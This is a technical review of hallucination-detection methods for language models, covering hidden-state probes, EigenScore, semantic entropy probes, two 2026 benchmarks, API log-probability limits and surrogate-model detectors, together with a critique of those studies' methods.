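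The best layer for a probe varies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it was between 12 and 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, between 14 and 16 of 32 for Mistral-7B, and 18 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. These layers are roughly 40% to 65% of the way through the models. Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers often did best. The safest approach is to test every layer by cross-validation, training probes on part of the labelled data and scoring them on the rest, in rotation. For 5,000 examples, this took Lee and colleagues about 30 seconds on one GPU once they had the hidden states.

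They then averaged the predictions of probes on the five best layers. This scored 0.954, about the same as the single best layer chosen with hindsight (0.952). The middle layer alone scored 0.941 and the last layer 0.918, so the middle layer is the better default for a developer who skips the search.

The layer search must not use the test data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, chooses the layer using a dataset's original statements and keeps that layer when testing on altered versions of them.

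The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Many probes read the last token of the answer or the average over all its tokens. Orgad and colleagues compared several positions:

| Probe position | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
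| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The gain from using the exact answer token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18, but locating that token takes an extra step. The probe at the end of the question (first row) runs before the model has written anything, so a system can use it to send doubtful questions elsewhere without generating an answer. But it gives the same score to every answer the model might then produce, whether right or wrong.

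The number of labels a probe needs depends on its design. Lee and colleagues got better results by compressing the hidden state to three numbers when they had 200 examples or fewer, and by using logistic regression on the full vector when they had 500 or more. They also ran two checks that any developer can copy. Answer length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.61, so the probes weren't just detecting long answers. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.50, the level expected by chance.

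### How complicated a probe needs to be

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is the probe that later papers most often use as a baseline. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell ran true and false statements through two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, and trained a separate network on each of five layers from the middle to the end of the model. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth to check that the network hadn't just learned about particular topics.

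Holding out a topic was too easy a test of the classifier. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the training statements were all affirmative, and researchers who later tested the classifier more widely concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

The network's extra layers don't seem to help either. Lee and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, and got an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.919 for SAPLMA. Their own neural network scored within 0.002 of the regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They also built 12 other, more elaborate designs, and none beat the regression.

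To explain why something so simple works, they averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers and of the correct ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}$$

The paper calls this difference the mean shift. Scoring each answer only by how far its hidden state lies in the direction of $\delta$ gave an AUROC of 0.834, so this one direction accounts for about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over chance. The other directions add 0.12 to the AUROC, which makes the paper's claim that the mean shift "overwhelmingly" dominates the signal too strong.

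The paper's other main evidence is that removing this direction, $\delta$, from the hidden states lowered AUROC to 0.499. But removing $\delta$ makes the averages of the two groups identical, and the best linear probe for two groups with identical averages gives every answer the same score. AUROC would fall the same way for any two groups of vectors, so the drop isn't evidence about hallucinations in particular.

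The remaining directions can still help. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is an error signal plus noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The group averages differ only in the first entry, so $\delta$ points along it. The second entry is useless on its own, but a probe that subtracts it from the first removes the noise and does better than $\delta$ alone. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier designed to make this kind of correction reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the single direction and the full probe.

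All these figures come from tests in which the model read correct and hallucinated responses supplied by the dataset instead of generating its own. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The direction learned from the pre-written responses scored 0.477 on these answers, no better than guessing, and was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers.

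Probes trained on a model's own answers also work, but their results are worse and vary much more than those on pre-written text. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained SAPLMA on answers by Llama-3.2-3B. Its AUROC was 0.84 on SciQ science questions and 0.50 on MMLU exam questions. An AUROC of 0.95 on pre-written text is therefore a poor guide to how well a deployed detector will perform.

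### Measuring the spread of hidden states

EigenScore uses hidden states without training a probe. Chen and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. If the answers mean similar things, these ten vectors should be similar too. The detector puts their covariances, which measure how closely each pair of vectors varies together, in a table $\Sigma$ with K rows and K columns for K answers, and computes

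$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K} \ln \det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is 0.001. Without the $\alpha I$ term, two identical answers would give an eigenvalue of 0 and a score of minus infinity.

If the vectors for two answers each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is $s$, the eigenvalues are $1.001 + s$ and $1.001 - s$. EigenScore is then about 0 for unrelated vectors, −0.51 when $s$ is 0.8, and −3.11 when the vectors are identical. Like kernel language entropy, it changes gradually with similarity. It doesn't need an entailment model to compare the answers, but it requires white-box access and still requires ten sampled answers.

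EigenScore, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model makes consistently, because ten answers with the same meaning have similar hidden states. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme hidden-state values during generation, on the theory that these values make a model overconfident. They set the limits at the top and bottom 0.2% of values from 3,000 recent tokens. If the theory is right, a model that was repeating an answer it only weakly favored will start to vary it. The model would presumably still repeat a false answer that it strongly favored.

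### Semantic entropy probes

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy, so a black-box score supplies the training labels for a white-box detector. Computing semantic entropy requires many samples, but the method needs them only during training. The trained probe runs on one answer and, unlike an ordinary probe, needs no correctness labels for its training.

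For each training question, the team saved a hidden state from the model's most likely answer. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed discrete semantic entropy. To get a yes-or-no label, they split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that minimized the total squared distance between each value and its group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.47 and 1.70, the best split falls between 0.33 and 0.90, with a total of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for a split between 0.90 and 1.47. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

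Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on five models with up to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had answered. Some of the highest scores arose because one of the question sets, BioASQ, mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones. Yes-or-no questions have few possible answers, so recognising them is often enough to predict low entropy.

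A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

Semantic entropy probes became popular because of the claim that they detect wrong answers better than accuracy probes on new datasets. Accuracy probes use the same hidden states but train on labels of right and wrong. When Kossen and colleagues trained and tested both kinds on questions from the same dataset, they performed about equally well, with average AUROC differences between −0.02 and +0.03. On datasets that neither had seen in training, semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of its answers. They were still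 less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

The team suggests that a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Weak regularisation may also have contributed, since both kinds of probe used the default penalty and an accuracy probe that overfits one dataset will transfer badly to another. All four datasets contain factual questions, so the experiment did not test transfer to other subjects, such as mathematics.

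Semantic entropy probes are also limited by their training labels. A consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, so its training label is "low". The better the probe learns to predict these labels, the more reliably it gives such errors a low risk score. An accuracy probe has a chance of catching them because its training labels mark them as wrong.

### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and the final hidden state summarizes them poorly. Srey and colleagues give the example of a model that calls Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, a city in Portugal. A measure of internal spread jumps at the word "Portugal" and then settles, so a detector that uses only the last token or an average can miss the error.

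Their detector instead computes three numbers for every token: its entropy, the overall spread of its hidden states across the model's layers, and how much those hidden states differ in direction. To measure the difference in direction, the detector scales the token's hidden state at every layer to length 1, averages the resulting vectors and subtracts the length of that average from 1. The result is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles. A small network then takes the whole sequence of numbers as input. With Ministral-8B, the average AUROC was 0.763 using the three numbers per token, 0.755 using the full hidden states, and 0.781 using the three numbers together with a compressed version of the hidden states.

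The answers in those tests were mostly short. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) covers longer texts and open models of up to 405 billion parameters. It reports that a simple probe on a single response performs about as well as methods that draw many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. The saving is largest for long answers because resampling regenerates all of the text.

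### Moving a probe to new questions

Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one of ten tasks, tested it on the others, and found that probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than scores based on token probabilities, which need no training. The better transfer of semantic entropy probes fits this pattern, since the four datasets used for them all required factual knowledge.

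Srey and colleagues measured the loss on a wider mix of trivia, science, medicine, mathematics and common sense. With Ministral-8B, the average AUROC of detectors that used only hidden states fell by 0.22, to 0.49, on datasets they had not trained on. On TriviaQA it fell by 0.43, from about 0.85 to about 0.41, so the detectors tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. Detectors that used the three-number summary of each token lost only 0.12 and ended at 0.61. A detector with fewer numbers to fit has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

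*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* helps explain these losses. Lee and colleagues compared the mean-shift directions of their three datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.12, so a probe aligned with one dataset's direction picks up very little of another's shift. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the directions for the two halves had a similarity of 0.85.

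They think this contrast suggests that different kinds of hallucination occupy different directions, and that formatting matters less. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share both a format and a kind of error. If probes do respond to format, even changing the prompt template could degrade a deployed detector.

Adapting a probe with some labelled examples from the new setting helps, but it doesn't restore the original accuracy. Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B probes to each new dataset with 500 of its examples and reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

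## How the two kinds of detector compare on the same answers

The experiments described so far used different models, questions and grading rules, so comparing a probe's AUROC of 0.95 in one with semantic entropy's 0.79 in another can't show which detector is better. Two benchmarks from 2026 run both kinds of detector on the same answers. In OpenHalDet (Li et al., 2026), a few white-box detectors did best on average. PARALLAX (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) concluded that most detectors perform near chance once the test no longer reveals the answer. The results differ most on RAGTruth, where the SAPLMA probe scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet and 0.46 in PARALLAX.

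### Sixteen detectors on one set of answers

Li and colleagues had four open models answer questions from 17 datasets. Eight test question answering, and the others cover answering from retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, coding, calls to software tools and multilingual reading. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the team dropped the abstentions. All the sampling methods used the same five extra answers, drawn at temperature 1. The team used 60% of each dataset to train the detectors that need training, and tested every detector on a separate 20%.

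The table shows the average AUROC across the eight question-answering datasets. MIND is a small neural network that takes as input the hidden state of the answer's last token and the average hidden state of all the answer's tokens.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
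| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, scored higher than semantic entropy on every model. The order was similar for Llama-3.3-70B, where averages across seven datasets were 0.80 for MIND, 0.72 for perplexity and 0.62 for semantic entropy.

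The best white-box detector beat the best gray-box or black-box detector by 0.04 to 0.06 on each of the four models, but the group averages were close. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average over all datasets was 0.665 for gray-box detectors, 0.661 for black-box and 0.659 for white-box. The white-box detectors ranged from 0.755 for MIND down to 0.567 for CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a claim and its denial get opposite scores. On the other three models, the white-box average was the highest, but by no more than 0.013.

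Even that lead depends on the task. With Llama-3.2-3B, MIND reached 0.88 on tool calls, while no black-box or gray-box detector exceeded 0.71. On summaries, SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant scored 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best white-box detector.

Some of these numbers rest on very few answers. The coding dataset HumanEval had only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the 95% confidence interval for MIND ran from 0.45 to 0.87. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, every published AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, which is consistent with a test set that has only 64 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counted as half. HotpotQA still makes up an eighth of the question-answering average. Asking Qwen3-8B whether its own answer was correct beats MIND on that average by 0.769 to 0.754, but MIND leads by 0.779 to 0.740 if HotpotQA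 is left out.

Li and colleagues also used the test answers to choose whether high or low values of each score indicate a wrong answer. If a detector ranks wrong answers as safer than right ones, its ranking is reversed, and none of the published AUROCs is below 0.50. Choosing the direction this way inflates the AUROCs of weak detectors, especially on small datasets. If HumanEval's 33 answers split into 10 right and 23 wrong, or the reverse, which fits the published AUROCs, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59.

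### What each detector costs to run

The team timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with up to 100 answers from each of four datasets. On average, perplexity took 4.5 seconds and SAPLMA 4.6, compared with 441 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant and 444 for semantic entropy. Nearly all the extra time went into generating five more answers. Even lexical similarity, which only compares the wording of the sampled answers, took 435 seconds.

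These times exclude the work of labelling answers to train a probe. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.58 in the timing run, against 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The drop may be due to training on only 60 answers (60% of 100), but a test set of about 20 answers is too small to be sure. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA came close to its best score on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

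### Why semantic entropy scored so low

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, far above its results here. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and grouped the answers with a RoBERTa entailment model because the DeBERTa model from earlier work was incompatible with their software. Both changes may have lowered its scores. But SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant used the same five samples and the same RoBERTa model, and scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher than semantic entropy on question answering.

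The benchmark's weighting of samples may matter more. It weights each sample in proportion to its probability, then adds up the weights in each group. Likely answers already appear more often among the samples, so this counts their probability twice. If each meaning has a single wording, the weighting in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats in the earlier temperature example. The version described earlier avoids this by counting each distinct text once.

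Long answers make the problem worse if the benchmark sums log-probabilities over all tokens, as its description suggests. If two solutions to a mathematics problem have total log-probabilities of −20 and −30, the second gets a weight of about 0.00005, so the entropy is close to zero even when they reach different results. This could help explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 and 0.52 on mathematics for the two Llama models, while lexical similarity scored 0.75 and 0.69 on the same samples.

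The discrete version has neither problem, but the benchmark does not include it. It might not have done much better, given its modest scores in the tests by Villani and colleagues.

### Tests that contain the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other models, using six collections of labelled answers. They report that four of these collections, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put the text of a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. A detector can then score well by picking up differences in wording, even if the model would never produce the hallucinated answer itself.

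To measure this shortcut, they built a baseline that compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer. It uses no probabilities or hidden states, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. They also introduced a probe called DRIFT, a logistic regression trained on the pairwise differences between hidden states from four upper layers. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B.

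| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
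| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The best evidence for the shortcut is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, which used live-generated responses instead of those in the corpus. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Similarly, in the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction learned from pre-written responses failed on a model's own answers.

Pre-written errors can differ from real ones because they are deliberate. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated samples in *HaluEval* (2023) on request. According to *UHGEval* (2023), one of the instructions told it to answer while misunderstanding the question. *UHGEval* questions whether such errors resemble the mistakes that models make when they answer freely.

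The text-similarity baseline is weaker evidence because it compares against the reference answer, which no deployed detector has. The published formula also gives only one number per question, so it's unclear how the baseline ranks right and wrong answers to the same question. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers would be a fairer control. The shortcut also doesn't help every detector, since SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

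Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their main conclusions on HaluBench and RAGTruth, where they say models answered freely. They report that only supervised probes clearly beat chance on HaluBench, reaching about 0.91, and that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

The paper's results table contradicts part of this. A probe on the variance of hidden states scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, and another method, PRISM, scored 0.39. The paper describes text similarity as no better than chance on freely generated answers, but in the table it scores 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on TruthfulQA. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical corpus, is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later table meant to verify the high scores.

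The study is poor evidence that resampling fails. The sampling methods may not have had a fair test, because the paper's reproducibility notes give a temperature of 0 for all generation. Ten samples at that temperature would be nearly identical, which leaves EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT little disagreement to measure, and EigenScore did score 0.50 on four of the six corpora. However, the notes may be wrong, since the variance probe could hardly have reached 0.78 at that temperature. The study also doesn't test semantic entropy directly, only probes that predict it.

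### Is it the access or the labels?

The strongest white-box detectors in both studies train on labelled answers from the same dataset used to test them, while semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and perplexity use no labels. Comparing SAPLMA with semantic entropy therefore changes both the access level and the supervision, and a difference in their results could come from either. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) lists access level and supervision separately for each method, which makes this problem easier to spot.

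In OpenHalDet, EigenScore, which uses hidden states but no labels, had no advantage over lexical similarity, a black-box score computed from the same five samples. EigenScore averaged 0.61 to 0.65 over all datasets, depending on the model, and lexical similarity matched or beat it on all four models. The benchmark computes EigenScore from the last available layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used the middle one, so a better choice of layer might help.

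Comparing the two studies also gives an unplanned test of supervision, because both ran detectors with the same names on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B but trained some of them differently.

| Detector | AUROC, Li and colleagues | Trained on | AUROC, Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | correctness labels | 0.75 | correctness labels |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | nothing | 0.59 | nothing |
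| MIND | 0.83 | correctness labels | 0.53 | labels derived from entropy |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.78 | correctness labels | 0.52 | semantic entropy |

SAPLMA and EigenScore had the same kind of supervision in both studies, and their scores differ by at most 0.06 between the two. MIND and the semantic entropy probe had correctness labels in only one study, and their scores differ by 0.30 and 0.26, respectively. The studies also used different answers and code, but the labels are the most likely reason for gaps this large.

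Li and colleagues' implementation notes describe training both MIND and the semantic entropy probe on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, although they list MIND as unsupervised and say that semantic entropy supervises the probe. The row for semantic entropy probes in this section's first table therefore shows how an ordinary accuracy probe performs, and it isn't evidence about the label-free method that Kossen and colleagues proposed.

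A complete comparison would also include a detector that trains on labels but uses only output-side signals. OpenHalDet has none. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include one, a classifier that uses statistics of the token probabilities, such as their average, minimum and variance over the answer. One of their tables marks it as needing no labels, but the paper describes a trained logistic classifier. Their results suggest that labels and access to hidden states both help. On TruthfulQA, plain log-probability scored 0.51, the trained classifier scored 0.62, and SAPLMA, which uses labels and hidden states, scored 0.75. On HaluBench, the scores were 0.56, 0.76 and 0.91. Labels account for nearly half of the total gain on TruthfulQA and more than half on HaluBench.

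Those figures come from corpora where text similarity scores 0.69 and 0.77, so wording may account for some of the gain at each step. They also depend on having labelled answers from the same source as the test. On unfamiliar datasets, a loss like the 0.22 that Srey and colleagues measured would erase the best white-box detectors' lead of 0.04 to 0.06 in OpenHalDet.

### Who wrote the answers

SAPLMA used correctness labels in both studies, so supervision can't explain why its scores on RAGTruth differ. The more likely explanation is that the two studies tested it on different answers.

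For *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators read responses from six models to each prompt and marked the passages that contained hallucinations. Two annotators labelled each response, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12 other models, so the human labels don't describe answers by any model in their study.

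Their description leaves two possibilities. Llama-3.3-70B may have read the stored answers as a surrogate model, so its hidden states would reflect how it processes text it did not write, and would not directly reflect the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Or it may have written new answers that kept the old labels. Any detector would then be expected to score near chance, because the labels were made for different text.

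If Llama-3.3-70B did read the stored answers, scores near chance are surprising. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates in RAGTruth's question-answering part that range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A detector that knew only which model wrote each answer, and used that model's hallucination rate as the risk score, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the 5,767 answers. A supervised probe could be expected to pick up some of the differences in style between the models, yet SAPLMA and DRIFT scored below 0.50. Either the sample was unusual or something went wrong in the pipeline, and in both cases the result doesn't support the paper's claim that 0.57 is the ceiling for detecting errors in answers based on retrieved documents.

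By the same calculation, a detector tested on RAGTruth answers from all six models together can reach an AUROC of 0.72 without distinguishing any one model's right answers from its wrong ones, so high scores on RAGTruth can be misleading. Agnimo and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting AUROC separately for each model.

Li and colleagues avoided the mismatch by having each tested model write its own answers to the RAGTruth prompts and having GPT-4o-mini label those answers. The two studies therefore use the same prompts and documents but different answers and labels. SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 is the better estimate of how well a probe detects a model's own errors on this task, although it relies on labels from an automatic judge, whereas human annotators labelled the original corpus.

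It is also unclear whether the models wrote their own answers for HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the answers freely generated but don't name the models that wrote them. They list one set of 500 answers, half right and half wrong, and use the corpus for all 12 of their models. If each model had written its own answers, the number of errors would have varied, so the answers probably came with the corpus.

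The scores fit that reading. SAPLMA scored 0.895 on HaluBench with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.911 with a 70-billion-parameter one, as might happen if both were given the same text. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.634 and 0.751 with the same models. If the tested models did not write the HaluBench answers, the score of 0.911 shows that a trained probe can recognise wrong answers in text that the probed model didn't write. This is useful when the weights of the model that wrote the answers are unavailable, but it doesn't show that a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes.

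## Scoring a model that can be reached only through an API

Most proprietary models can be reached only through an API that returns text and sometimes token probabilities, as Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) note in *From Tokens to Semantics*. A developer who wants white-box features can have an open-weight model, called a surrogate, read the answer and take the features from that model. Recent tests show that surrogates can detect answers that misreport a supplied document, but there is much less evidence that they can detect errors when no document is supplied.

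### What the APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page documents one of the company's two main text interfaces. A response contains the text, the reason the model stopped and the token counts. Developers can also request the log-probability of each token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position, though the API may return fewer. The response has no field for hidden states or attention weights.

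OpenAI's strongest models don't support these log-probability options. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability and temperature settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much hidden working the model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't allow "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow it, so a developer can get token probabilities from them by turning reasoning off.

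Anthropic's API has offered even less. According to a September 2025 version of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, requests written in OpenAI's format can return only one answer each, and the log-probability setting has no effect. Google's support for log-probabilities has varied by model. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another user found that Google's newer Interactions API leaves out the settings for requesting log-probabilities.

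Even an API that supports token probabilities may return fewer than a detector needs. Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and got only one. Perplexity and the lowest token probability still work, because they use only the tokens that the model chose. Top-k entropy, as defined earlier, fails because rescaling a single probability to sum to 1 always gives 1, which makes the entropy zero for every token. The limit may not be permanent, since a user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* later successfully requested 20 candidates from GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the model had to follow a fixed output format. A detector should therefore check that the probabilities have arrived, rather than treat an empty list as a sign of confidence.

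Resampling has become more awkward too. OpenAI's newer models reject the setting that asks for several answers at once, so each resample needs its own request. Developers often can't set the temperature either. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets it can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers. An ignored setting is harder to notice than an error because the detector appears to work while sampling at a temperature the developer didn't choose.

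### How a wrapper produces a score

A wrapper is software placed around a model's API that scores each answer without access to the model's weights. A wrapper that uses both resampling and a surrogate does the following:

1. It sends the question, with any source document, to the API and receives an answer.
2. It sends the same request several more times and computes a black-box signal, such as semantic entropy, from the answers.
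3. It joins the question, the source and the first answer into one text and passes this text through the surrogate. The surrogate only reads, so it processes all the tokens in a single pass.
4. It saves the surrogate's features for the tokens of the answer, such as their probabilities, their hidden states and the attention they pay to the source.
5. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns all these numbers into one risk score, which the wrapper returns with the answer.

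Such a wrapper is a hybrid detector, although its white-box features come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. Both surrogate detectors described below skip step 2, which makes them much cheaper.

The generator and the surrogate usually split text into tokens differently. "Marseille" might be one token for the generator and three for the surrogate, so token probabilities from the API don't line up with the surrogate's hidden states. A developer can match them by their position in the text, or reduce each set to a few numbers for the whole answer before combining them.

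### What a surrogate can and cannot know

Suppose two proprietary models both answer "Lyon" to the birthplace question, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.40. The surrogate receives the same text in both cases, so it computes the same features and the same score. No choice of surrogate or classifier can avoid this, because the generator's uncertainty isn't part of the input. Pesaranghader and Li similarly note that entropy computed by a separate model measures that model's uncertainty about the text, and can be biased if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

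A surrogate can still respond to three signs of likely error. It can detect a conflict between the answer and a supplied source, which requires reading ability more than knowledge. It can assign a low probability to a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. It may also be uncertain about the same questions as the generator, if similar questions are hard for both models.

The last two depend on which facts the surrogate has learned. A small model that hasn't learned which protein variant sotorasib targets has no basis for preferring G12C to G12D. It may also have learned the same errors as the generator if both were trained on similar web text. But when the surrogate has learned the correct fact, it can expose a consistent error that resampling can't, because its score doesn't depend on whether the generator changes its answer.

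Borrowing another model's confidence dates from at least 2023, when Shrivastava and colleagues combined the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words with probabilities from Llama 2. With equal weights, a stated confidence of 0.9 and a surrogate probability of 0.5 would average 0.7. LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses quantities such as eigenvalues to summarise the internal states produced by a model's attention and feed-forward parts. In a later comparison on question-answering responses from RAGTruth, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72 with three surrogates of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

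### Measuring attention to the source

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, built a detector for hallucinations in answers based on a supplied source. They tested seven surrogates with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. The detector uses 18 kinds of feature. It measures some of them separately for every layer and every attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention weights within a layer), which produces between 491 and 2,135 numbers in total.

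Most of these numbers describe how much each head attends to the source and how widely it spreads its attention. Others record the size of the hidden states at each layer or how early the surrogate settles on its next token. Three features, the average, minimum and trend, track attention to the source over the course of the answer. For each answer token, the detector sums each head's attention to all the source tokens, then averages this sum over every head and layer. If four tokens get 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05, the average is 0.275, the minimum is 0.05 and the trend is −0.11 per token. An answer with 0.275 at every token would have the same average, so the minimum and trend help show where the answer departs from the source.

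The detector uses more than the surrogate's internals. One of its 18 features is the score of HHEM-2.1, a separate hallucination detector from Vectara, and Singh and colleagues don't report results with that feature removed. They do report that the two attention features account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers, a random forest. But those features also make up 85% to 96% of the numbers in the input, so they would have roughly the same share if every number were equally useful.

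Another result exaggerates the value of attention. Singh and colleagues weighted each head by how well it separated faithful answers from hallucinated ones, and found that this raised AUROC by 0.43 to 0.52 over the plain average of attention to the source. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a gain of 0.52 means the plain average scored 0.48 or less, which is worse than chance. High attention to the source presumably indicates a faithful answer, so it should mean low risk. If the weighted version scored 0.75 and the plain average 0.25, reversing the sign of the plain average would also give 0.75. Much of the reported gain could therefore come from correcting the direction of the score.

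The team collected 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets and used 70% of them, about 50,500, for training. The best results on RAGTruth came from a second version trained on 10,563 RAGTruth answers alone. With this version, the seven surrogates reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 0.825, only 0.012 below the best. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat an 8-billion-parameter one, a result the paper emphasizes, but the difference is at most 0.005, which is smaller than the sampling error of roughly 0.01 on a test set of about 2,260 answers.

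The split between training and test data may have inflated these scores. RAGTruth has six models answer each prompt, and 10,563 is not a multiple of six, so at least one prompt must have answers in both sets. If the team assigned answers at random, about 99.8% of the test answers shared a prompt with at least one training answer. A classifier could then learn that certain documents tend to produce errors.

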